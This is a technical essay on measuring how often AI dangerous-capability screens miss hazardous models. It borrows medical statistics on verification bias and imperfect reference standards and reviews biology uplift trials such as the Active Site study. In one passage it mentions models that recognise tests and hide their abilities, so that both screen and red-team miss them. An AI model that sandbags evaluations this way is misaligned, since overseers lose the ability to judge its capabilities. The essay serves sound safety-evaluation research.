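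One study reported 100% sensitivity for a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, after a correction based on 122 examinations of 435 women. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed case would have reduced this estimate to 70%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, would not reveal this uncertainty, because data with no missed cases can only produce resamples with none. In the 20-model example, the bootstrap interval for the screen's sensitivity would run from 100% to 100%.

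### Who gets checked, and why

Even with plenty of data, the correction is valid only if the developer chooses which models to check based on the screen result alone. Statisticians then call the unchecked outcomes *missing at random*. The developer can check all flagged models and few unflagged ones, as long as the unflagged models it checks are dangerous as often as those it doesn't check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that if doctors also use other patient information to decide on referrals, the predictive values become biased too.

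AI developers have many reasons to check an unflagged model that go beyond its screen score:

- **Staff concern.** An engineer may notice that a model is surprisingly good at planning experiments and ask for a closer look. If such hunches are any good, the checked models are dangerous more often than the unchecked ones, and the correction overestimates the number of misses.
- **Commercial importance.** A flagship model is more likely to get an expensive evaluation than a small or specialised one. If flagships are also more capable, the effect is the same as with staff concern. But a little-used model trained on biology papers could be the most dangerous of all and never get a check.
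- **Release timing.** A company in a hurry to match a competitor might skip an optional evaluation. If the models it rushes out tend to be its strongest, the checked ones are safer than average, and the correction underestimates the misses.

Commercial importance can contribute to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's 2026 policy defines one threshold partly by usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so two equally capable models could fall on different sides of it because one has more users.

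If the developer records its reasons, it can apply the correction separately within each group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes such an extension for cases where several screening tests determine who receives the definitive test. With few models, some groups may contain no checked models. Suppose three of the 12 unflagged models are flagships and nine are small, and both checked models are flagships. The developer then has no estimate for the small models.

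### Bounds without assumptions

Instead of correcting the estimate, we can ask which values the data permit. Anywhere from none to all of the ten unchecked models could be dangerous, so the sensitivity of the screen on these 20 models lies between 4/14, or 29%, and 100%. In general, the lower bound when every flagged model has been checked is

hits / (hits + known misses + unchecked unflagged models)

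Economists call this approach *partial identification*. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) traces such bounds to 1989 work by Charles Manski and applies them to the early COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested and most of those who had were ill.

Kosinski and Barnhart, in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), consider sensitivity together with specificity, the share of harmless models that the screen clears. They call the set of all pairs that fit the data the *test ignorance region*. In the 20-model example, the naive sensitivity is 100% and the naive specificity is 2/6, or 33%, but these cannot both be right. A sensitivity of 100% requires all ten unchecked models to be harmless, which would make the specificity 12/16, or 75%. A specificity of 33% requires all ten to be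 dangerous, which would make the sensitivity 29%. The two naive estimates for the heart scan cannot both be right either, and any sensitivity from 10% to 83% fits the data.

Screening more models does not narrow the bounds. If the developer screens another 20 models and neither flags nor checks any of them, the lower bound drops from 29% to 4/34, or 12%. A developer could raise the lower bound by leaving minor models out of the count, so a published bound needs a list of the models it covers.

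If the developer drew the two checked models at random, we can rule out the worst cases. With nine dangerous models among the 12, the chance of drawing two harmless ones is 3/12 × 2/11 = 4.5%. With eight, it is 4/12 × 3/11 = 9.1%. The 95% level therefore allows up to eight misses, which puts the lower limit on sensitivity at 4/(4 + 8), or 33%. Random selection raises that limit by only four points because only two models were drawn.

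### How much hidden selection would matter

Most developers will not have chosen which models to check at random, but they will know something about how they chose. Sensitivity analysis (unrelated to the sensitivity of a test) shows how much the answer changes as the assumed selection becomes more or less lopsided. An early method by Zhou requires, for each test result, the ratio between the chances of verification for patients with and without the disease. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, note that these ratios are usually unknown, so analysts enter a range for each and get a range of sensitivities.

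Stoye uses odds instead of probabilities. Let κ be the odds that a dangerous unflagged model gets checked, divided by the odds for a harmless unflagged one. If κ is 1, which models get checked is unrelated to danger. If κ is 5, the developer is good at choosing dangerous models to check, and if κ is below 1, it is more likely to check a given harmless model than a given dangerous one.

Stoye's formula is easiest to see in Cronin and Vickers' cancer example, where 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If κ is 1, the scans missed 50 cases and their sensitivity is 57%. If κ is 3, meaning doctors were good at picking out the patients with cancer, the scans missed about 21 cases and their sensitivity is 76%. If κ is 1/3, they missed 113 cases and their sensitivity is 37%. A moderate amount of hidden selection therefore changes the estimated sensitivity by about 20 percentage points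 in either direction.

For the 20 models, the formula would give zero misses whatever the value of κ, because it treats the observed share of dangerous models, 0/2, as exact. We need a small-sample version. If *d* of the 12 unflagged models are dangerous, the chance that both checked models are harmless is

*H* / (*H* + κ*d*(12 − *d*) + κ²*d*(*d* − 1)/2), where *H* = (12 − *d*)(11 − *d*)/2

The largest *d* for which this chance is at least 5% gives the lower limit on sensitivity.

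| κ | Most misses compatible with the data | 95% lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

To claim 100% sensitivity on this evidence, the developer would have to argue that its staff were about a hundred times better than chance at spotting dangerous models the screen missed, a level of skill that would leave little need for the screen.

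In the COVID-19 application, Stoye assumes only that κ is at least 1, meaning infected people were no less likely to get a test than uninfected people. That was reasonable when doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. The equivalent assumption for AI would guarantee a lower limit of 33%, the same value as under random selection. The assumption fails if developers avoid evaluations they expect to produce bad results or rush their best models to release.

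### Ordering models by how advanced they are

A *monotonicity* assumption, that a less advanced model is no more dangerous than a more advanced one, allows much stronger conclusions. Suppose all 20 models are ranked by the computing power used to train them, and one of the two checked unflagged models ranks highest among the 12 unflagged models. The deep evaluation found it harmless, so by assumption the other 11 are harmless too. The screen therefore missed no dangerous models, and its sensitivity on these models is 100%.

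The result depends on which model the developer checked. If *k* unchecked, unflagged models rank above every model known to be harmless, monotonicity cannot rule out that all of them are dangerous, and the lower bound on sensitivity is 4/(4 + *k*). With three such models, the bound is 57%. Monotonicity can also show that the screen missed a dangerous model. If one of those three ranks above a model that the deep evaluation found dangerous, then that higher-ranked model must also be dangerous, and sensitivity is at most 4/5.

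The conclusion depends on the ranking being correct. Ranking models by screen score would be convenient, since every model has one, but it assumes that no dangerous model scores below a harmless one, which is the point in question. Every flagged model scores higher than every unflagged one, and four flagged models turned out to be harmless. Under this ranking, all 12 unflagged models would therefore be harmless and the sensitivity would be 100%, even if the developer had never checked an unflagged model. In the first invented example, a harmless model outscored three of the four dangerous ones, so the assumption would have been false.

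Training compute and release date are better choices because they do not come from the screen's questions, but both have problems. Since OpenAI can now sometimes improve a model without a major new training run, a model with less training compute may be the more dangerous one. Further training on specialised data can have the same effect in one domain. Release date can mislead because small, cheap models may come out after flagships.

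The assumption is most plausible within one family of models that differ mainly in size. If the largest is harmless, its smaller siblings probably are too. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic similarly notes that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models. The inference does not work in reverse, since a harmless small model is little evidence about the flagship. A lower price also does not mean that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship and two successively cheaper models, all of which the company treats as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. This is compatible with monotonicity, which allows ties, but a developer that could afford to check only the cheapest models could not have used monotonicity to clear the rest.

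The checked models allow a partial test of this assumption. In the example, four are dangerous and six are harmless, which makes 24 pairs of one dangerous and one harmless model. If the harmless model is more advanced in any pair, the assumption is false. If all four dangerous models rank above all six harmless ones, the ranking is probably related to danger, because a random ranking would do this only once in 210 times. But eight of the ten checked models were flagged, and the assumption has to hold for the unflagged ones. When the screen misses an unusual dangerous model because it tests the wrong skill, that model is also likely to rank below some harmless ones.

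Even if a detection rate of 100% is justified, it applies only to these 20 models. When a screen catches all four of four dangerous models, the exact binomial upper limit on its miss rate for future models is still 53%.

### Bayesian corrections

If the developer chose the two unflagged models at random, a uniform prior on the share of unflagged models that are dangerous gives an average sensitivity estimate of 69%, with a 95% lower limit of 36%. A Beta(1, 9) prior, whose mean share is one in ten, gives an average of 86% and a lower limit of 57%. We cannot determine from the two checks which prior is better.

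A prior on κ can also allow for hidden selection. Arifin and Yusof list several methods of this type, including one that puts beta priors on Zhou's ratios. A small sample contains almost no information about the selection, so the posterior stays close to the prior.

They also describe a method by Hajivandi and colleagues for studies that verify no negative results. The method relies on an estimate of how common the disease is. In the example, this would mean dividing the four hits by the expected number of dangerous models among the 20. With four hits, the estimated sensitivity depends entirely on what we believe about models that nobody has checked. It is 100% if we believe that 20% of the 20 models are dangerous, 67% if we believe 30% are, and 40% if we believe 50% are.

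In *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses*, de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues (2012) combine data from several studies, some with verification bias and some without. They use only the unbiased studies to estimate how test results are distributed among typical patients, then use all the studies to estimate how often patients with each result have the disease. They combine the two estimates using Bayes' rule to get the test's sensitivity.

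One example is a cheap laboratory test for a receptor that marks an aggressive form of breast cancer. Eight of the 17 studies of the test had verification bias. In the unbiased studies, 63% to 85% of patients had low scores, compared with 3% to 57% in the biased ones. Only about 3% of low-scoring patients had the receptor, but low scores were so common that this 3% made up roughly one in eight positive cases.

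AI companies could pool their results in the same way. All of them could contribute paired evaluations, and at least some would have to supply the screen results of all their models, including those they never checked, which would take little effort. However, de Groot and colleagues still assume that the estimated share of patients with the disease at each test score is unbiased, which is the Begg–Greenes assumption again. If every company checks only the unflagged models that worry its staff, pooling will give a more precise answer with the same bias. The method also has to estimate how much the studies differ, which is hard with three or four companies.

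Stoye's warning about an earlier analysis of COVID-19 data applies to any prior on the false omission rate. That analysis assumed that 10% to 40% of negative test results were wrong, so no data could have brought its upper bound on the infection rate below 40%. Where one test in ten was positive, the assumption also implied that the tests caught only 22% to 53% of infections, well below any plausible figure. An assumption about the models a screen has cleared can likewise fix the screen's miss rate in advance, so it is worth working out the implied miss rate before looking at the data.

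### Random checks of unflagged models

The simplest remedy is to choose some unflagged models at random and give them the same deep evaluation as the flagged ones. The Begg–Greenes assumption then holds by design, so nobody has to guess κ or defend a ranking. The table shows the lower limit on sensitivity for the 12 unflagged models if every check finds the model harmless.

| Unflagged models checked | 95% lower limit if chosen at random | Lower bound however chosen |
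|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 29% |
| 4 | 44% | 33% |
| 6 | 57% | 40% |
| 8 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 67% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

Random selection helps most in the middle of the table. Six random checks do more than eight that the developer chose for unknown reasons.

With a larger stock of unflagged models, 29 clean random checks put the false omission rate below 10% with 95% confidence, because 0.9^29 is 4.7%. This holds however many unflagged models there are, but the miss rate also depends on how many dangerous models the screen has caught. Suppose there are 300 unflagged models, counting minor versions. A false omission rate below 10% then means fewer than 30 misses. The screen's sensitivity is therefore above 50% if it has caught 30 dangerous models, but we can only say it is above 12% if it has caught four. To show that sensitivity is at least 80% when the screen has caught 30, the developer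 would need 93 clean checks.

Random checks do not remove the instability that Cronin and Vickers found either. If one of the 29 checks found a dangerous model, the estimated number of misses among the 300 would be about ten, and the corrected sensitivity would fall from 100% to 74%. But the developer would also have found a dangerous model it had believed safe, and could look for others like it.

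Models that pass the screen can have different chances of being checked. Dangerous models are probably more common just below the cut-off, so a developer might check a random half of the models there and a random tenth of the rest. Each miss found near the cut-off would then count as two, and each miss found further down as ten. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*, and it works only if every model that passes has a known chance above zero of being checked.

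Exempting the lowest scorers from checks would be a mistake. One prostate cancer study that corrected for verification bias found no cancers among men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9. Using data from the trial that offered biopsies regardless of PSA, Cronin and Vickers estimated that this group might have contained well over 100 cancers. *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men* cites other results from Thompson and colleagues that show cancer in 6.6% of men with a PSA below 0.5.

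Cronin and Vickers point out that random verification exposes healthy patients to unnecessary procedures. For AI models, it mainly takes money and expert time, and may delay a release. A developer could reduce these burdens by reserving some evaluations it already plans to run, such as OpenAI's deep dives, for randomly chosen unflagged models. If it also published the odds of selection and the results, outsiders could calculate a limit on the miss rate without having to trust the company's reasons for choosing those models.

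## Statistical theory: when the deep evaluation can itself be wrong

The calculations so far have assumed that the deep evaluation is always right. But red-teamers can overlook a prompt that works, and a trial can end without a clear difference between its groups even though the model helped. Medical statisticians call a standard of comparison that can be wrong an *imperfect reference standard*. Its errors can make a screen look worse or better than it is, and even a poor screen can look perfect.

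### What a null trial can rule out

A trial has a *null result* if the people with the model did not do significantly better than the people without it. The trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, so power is the trial's sensitivity to that effect. Suppose each group has *n* people, and the success rates are *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it. By the normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

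*p*₁ − *p*₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *n*)

The 1.645 keeps false positives to 5%, and the 0.842 is the extra margin needed for 80% power.

The Active Site trial of laboratory novices (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) provides realistic numbers. It had about 76 people per group, and 6.6% of those without AI succeeded. With these values, the equation holds when *p*₁ is about 20%, so the models would have had to roughly triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

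| True success rate with the model | Power | Chance of a real effect after a null result, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 46% |
| 13.2% (double) | 39% | 39% |
| 15% | 52% | 34% |
| 20% (triple) | 80% | 17% |
| 25% | 94% | 6% |

The last column applies Kaur's formula for clean red-team results. A null result multiplies the odds of a real effect by (1 − power)/0.95. A null result from this trial lowers the probability that the model doubles people's success from 50% to only 39%.

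Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of 18.8% without AI. At that rate, the same number of people could have detected slightly less than a doubling. After the trial, they calculated that they had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 250 people per group for 80% power and about 440 for 95% power, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. This makes false positives less likely, but in a one-sided test it would reduce the trial's power from 80% to 46% for detecting a rise to 20%. A developer that wants to clear a model should worry more about low power than about false positives.

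Some trials are far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. If a trial has five people per group and nobody succeeds without AI, at least four of the five people with AI must succeed for an exact test to be significant at the 5% level. If AI raised each person's chance of success from zero to 50%, this would happen only 19% of the time.

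*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a pilot with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should aim for description instead. This is sensible advice for a study of ten people. But a description of where people got stuck doesn't establish that a model is harmless, so such a study doesn't justify a "no" in a table of paired evaluations.

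Adding participants would not fix the other causes of a misleading null result. METR points out that a trial measures both what the model can do and how well the participants use it. Novices who ask vague questions may get much less from a model than a practised attacker would. If participants use the public version, refusals may also hide what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, though the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers. In a short trial, people who were still making progress when time ran out are counted as failures.

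A control group with too much help can also hide the AI's effect. In one task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants received the published paper describing the method they needed, which probably left less room for the AI to help. Participants in the control group may also secretly use AI.

Finally, a null result may be correct but out of date. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models in the trial made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial therefore cannot serve as the deep evaluation of a 2026 model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that people may take a null result to mean there is no risk when they should conclude that the study design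 could not detect the risk.

### When the two tests err independently

Let *u* be the deep evaluation's sensitivity and *v* its false-alarm rate. As before, *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *m* is the screen's miss rate and *f* is its false-alarm rate. We assume that the two tests err independently, meaning that once we know whether a model is dangerous, the result of one test does not help predict the result of the other.

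The deep evaluation then labels a share *pu* of all models dangerous correctly and a share (1 − *p*)*v* dangerous wrongly. The screen fails to flag a share *m* of the first group and 1 − *f* of the second, so

apparent miss rate = [*pum* + (1 − *p*)*v*(1 − *f*)] / [*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*]

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives an equivalent formula for medical tests.

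Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The deep evaluation detects half of the dangerous models and wrongly labels 5% of the harmless ones as dangerous. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Truly dangerous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Deep evaluation finds danger | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| Deep evaluation finds danger, screen does not flag | 15 | 28 | 43 |

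The apparent miss rate is 43/185, or 23%, although the true rate is 10%. Most of the apparent misses are harmless models that the screen correctly cleared.

This bias comes from the deep evaluation's false alarms, not its low sensitivity. Without false alarms, the screen's apparent miss rate would be exactly 10%, even though the deep evaluation would still overlook half of the dangerous models. The screen misses the same share of the dangerous models that the deep evaluation overlooks as of those it finds, so losing the overlooked models makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, make the general point that ignoring a standard's false positives exaggerates the new test's false negatives. The bias is worse when dangerous models are rare. If only 10% of the models were dangerous, the apparent miss rate would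 be 43%.

A single apparent miss also no longer proves that the screen's miss rate is above zero. In the table, only 15 in 43 apparent misses (35%) are real.

If the deep evaluation's error rates are known, the true miss rate can be calculated from the apparent one. Sherwin gives an example with 110 patients and an apparent miss rate of 24%. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the corrected miss rate is 9%. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, it is 15%. In the second case, Sherwin's formula puts the new test's specificity at 101.5%, which the paper reports as 100%. Impossible values like this arise when the assumed error rates don't fit the data, or by chance in small samples. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, includes one that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single corrected value.

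The design of a randomised trial gives rough error rates. The significance level limits false positives due to chance to about 5%, and a power calculation gives the trial's sensitivity to an assumed effect. Expert red-teaming has no equivalent, so any correction for its errors has to start from guessed error rates.

### When both tests fail for the same reason

Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A screen and a red-team exercise are often more alike. They may use the same version of the model with the same tools, and weak elicitation may cause both to miss the same capability.

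In another scenario with the same 1,000 models, the deep evaluation never raises a false alarm, and the 30 dangerous models the screen misses are the ones that refuse most biology questions. Red-teamers working with the same refusing versions could miss all 30 too. The screen would then have flagged all 150 dangerous models the red-teamers found, so its apparent miss rate would be zero, and the 30 shared misses would be recorded as correct clearances. SecureBio lists models that recognise tests and hide their abilities among the unsolved problems of evaluation, and such models could have the same effect.

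Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe this with a covariance *c*, which is added to the probability that both tests detect a true case. Without false alarms in the deep evaluation,

apparent miss rate = *m* − *c*/*u*

In the example, *c* can be as high as 0.05, which is just enough to reduce the apparent miss rate from 10% to zero. If the deep evaluation finds only half of the dangerous models, a screen that misses 40% of them could have an apparent miss rate of zero.

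A smaller dependence can also distort the estimated miss rate. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example of a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a reference standard that detects half of all cases. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the test's sensitivity appears to be 96%, so its miss rate appears to be 4% instead of the true 20%.

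This can happen even when the tests share no flaw. Dendukuri and Joseph note that a severe parasitic infection is easier to see under a microscope, so if another test also depends on severity, both tests will tend to miss the same mild cases. Similarly, suppose half of the dangerous models are barely past the threshold, and the screen catches 80% of these while the deep evaluation catches 20%. For the other half, the figures are 100% and 80%. The averages are still 90% and 50%, but the apparent miss rate is 4%, because most of the models the deep evaluation catches are from the half that the screen always catches.

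Shared misses and the deep evaluation's false alarms bias the estimate in opposite directions. The screen's true miss rate is 10% throughout this table.

| Deep evaluation's false-alarm rate | Errors independent | Both tests weaker near the threshold | Deep evaluation shares all of the screen's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 1% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| 5% | 23% | 18% | 15% |

The table assumes that the tests' false alarms are independent. If leaked answers or some other common cause made both tests flag the same harmless models, the apparent miss rates in the lower two rows would be lower.

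In medical research, retesting only the cases on which two tests disagree is called *discrepancy analysis*. According to the review of evaluation methods, it is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. In the example with independent errors, suppose a perfect third test settled every disagreement. It would confirm 15 of the 43 apparent misses and find that 135 of the apparent false alarms were dangerous models. But it would not examine the 15 dangerous models that both tests missed or the seven harmless ones that both flagged. The estimated miss rate would fall from 23% to 5%, half the true rate. A repeat test with stronger elicitation can reveal shared misses only if it includes models that both tests cleared.

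### Latent class models

If both tests' error rates are unknown, researchers can try to estimate them by fitting a *latent class model* to the pattern of agreement and disagreement between the tests. The latent class is the true, unobserved state of each case.

Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by giving both tests to two populations. Each population yields a two-by-two table, in which three of the four cells are free to vary once the total is fixed. The two tables therefore provide six independent numbers, enough to estimate six unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population. The method requires that the tests' errors are independent, that their error rates are the same in both populations, and that the disease rates differ. There must also be some reason to believe the tests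 are better than chance, because a solution with healthy and ill people swapped fits the data equally well.

They applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the standard test and 3.1% for the new one. A separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well here.

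With a single population, there are more unknowns than data.

| Design | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| The same, with correlated errors | 7 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| The same, with correlated errors | 8 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

Walter and Irwig (1988) conclude in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that estimating all the parameters without further constraints takes at least three tests, even when the tests' errors are independent. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) report in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that adding terms for correlated errors leaves their model without a unique estimate.

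In the first invented example, the screen had two hits, two misses, two false alarms and 14 correct clearances across 20 models. If the deep evaluation is perfect, the screen's miss rate is 50%. If the screen is perfect instead, its miss rate is zero, and the deep evaluation missed two of four dangerous models and wrongly flagged two of 16 harmless ones. Both explanations fit the table exactly, and they would fit equally well with 20,000 models in the same proportions. An analyst who considers them equally likely before seeing the data will therefore still consider them equally likely afterwards.

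Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, use priors to choose between such explanations. They studied a parasitic infection in 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal. Stool examinations were positive for 25% of them and blood tests for 77%. They set a prior for each test's error rates from expert opinion and earlier studies, and estimated that 76% of the refugees were infected, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. When they widened the prior intervals by ten percentage points, the lower limit dropped to 41%.

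The 95% interval for the blood test's specificity was 31% to 96% before the data and 36% to 95% after, so the study added almost no information about it. Dendukuri and Joseph add that the prior still matters even with an infinite sample, because more data only narrow the set of explanations that fit.

AI developers have only a few paired evaluations and no long clinical experience to base priors on. They could try Hui and Walter's method with older and newer models as the two populations, since newer models are probably dangerous more often. But the screen and the deep evaluation would each need to have the same error rates in both populations. Those rates will change if most newer models pass the screen at expert level, or if trial participants have learned to use AI better.

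Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to fix some of them by assumption. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* does this in a cancer example, assuming that recorded diagnoses are never false positives and that the reference standard errs independently of the screening test. The first assumption might suit a red-team exercise in which experts verify every dangerous answer. The second would assume that weak elicitation never causes the screen and the deep evaluation to fail together.

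### Entering a trial as a probability

Yes-or-no coding treats a null result from ten people the same as one from a thousand. An analyst can instead assign each model a probability *q* of being dangerous, based on its trial and on background knowledge but not on its screen score. If the screen and the trial err independently, an unflagged model contributes

*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)

to the likelihood, and a flagged one contributes

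*q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

Multiplying these over all models shows which values of *m* and *f* fit best. If every *q* is 0 or 1, the calculation is the same as for a perfect deep evaluation.

Dividing the sum of *q* over the unflagged models by its sum over all models gives a badly wrong miss rate. This calculation doesn't account for an unflagged model being less likely to be dangerous than a flagged one with the same deep evaluation result. In the example of 1,000 models with independent errors, *q* is 81% after a positive deep evaluation and 18% after a negative one. The calculation gives a miss rate of 45%, while using the likelihood gives the true rate of 10%.

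To choose *q*, the analyst must decide how much uplift counts as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company for defining its threshold as "material uplift" without giving a number. The choice of threshold can matter more than the trial result. Hong and colleagues pooled information across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They put the probability of any improvement at 77.8%. A log-normal curve fitted to the 95% interval gives approximate probabilities for larger effects.

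| Uplift that counts as dangerous | *q* | How strongly an unflagged result favours a 50% miss rate over a 10% one |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 78% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1.5 times the success rate | 30% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Twice the success rate | 7% | 1.04 to 1 |

The last column supposes that a screen with a 20% false-alarm rate had not flagged the model. If the trial were coded as a plain "no", it would provide no evidence about the screen's miss rate. Without that coding, the trial provides some evidence of a high miss rate if any improvement counts as dangerous, but almost none if only a doubling counts.

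These probabilities allow for chance but not for unskilled users or a trial that ended too early. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the trial could not have detected the danger, and would put the probability of danger at 50% without the trial. The 7% then becomes 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 16%. The analyst should make these judgements before seeing the screen score. Otherwise they may choose a low *q* because the score was low, and the screen will seem to agree with the trial more than it does.

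## Randomised trials with human participants

Most published uplift trials have tested models that already scored above human experts on biology benchmarks. A capability screen would flag these models, so the trials can identify hits and false alarms but not misses. They are still the best evidence on how much models with high benchmark scores help real people. A few earlier trials came close to testing an unflagged model.

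### Trials of models that scored below experts

The research institute RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 64% of the time if the models had no effect). OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students and compared people who had GPT-4 and the web with those who had only the web. It found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written by staff at Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights, reports both results.

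Neither trial clearly fits into one cell of the two-by-two table. RAND did not name the models it tested in the summer of 2023, so nobody can match them with a benchmark score. OpenAI named its model, GPT-4, but most of the tests that developers now use as biology screens came later. GPT-4 would probably have fallen below an expert-level cut-off, since its successor GPT-4o scored well below human experts on the test of laboratory protocols mentioned earlier. Clearing GPT-4 would then have been a miss if the mild improvement was real and large enough to count as dangerous. If the null result is right, the clearance would have been correct and would provide no information about the miss rate.

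*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a pilot with a later model, OpenAI's o1. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur 26% of the time.

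Participants who failed the first attempt could try again after brief advice from an expert. This brought the o1 group to four successes out of five. The paper gives the control group's final total as three out of five, but its account of the second attempt adds up to two. The final gap was therefore one or two people, compared with two on the first attempt.

Of the models in these trials, o1 may be the best candidate for a miss. Its preview version scored just below the experts on the protocol test, so a screen that used only this test with an expert-level cut-off might well have cleared it. That would have been a miss if o1 really tripled people's chance of success, and if that counts as dangerous for such a common procedure. But the whole difference on the first attempt came from two people. And a screen made of virology questions, on which experts average only about 22%, might have flagged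 o1.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far ran from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, working on five tasks without instruction. Three of the tasks formed a core series that models how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

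The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Hong and colleagues chose these models because they did well on three biology benchmarks, so the trial selected models by their screen results. According to METR (2026), o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so any screen with a cut-off near expert level would have flagged it.

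Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports these success rates:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. Four people with AI and five without succeeded, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without succeeded at this task (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested several tasks and the people who kept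 attending were no longer a purely random sample.

AI helped more with partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The 22 results are not independent, because someone who gives up on a task early also fails all its later steps. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

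Partial progress matters because a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and could finish with a few more months of practice. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the core tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make the steps work together, so even a large improvement in this trial would not have shown that novices could build a virus on their own.

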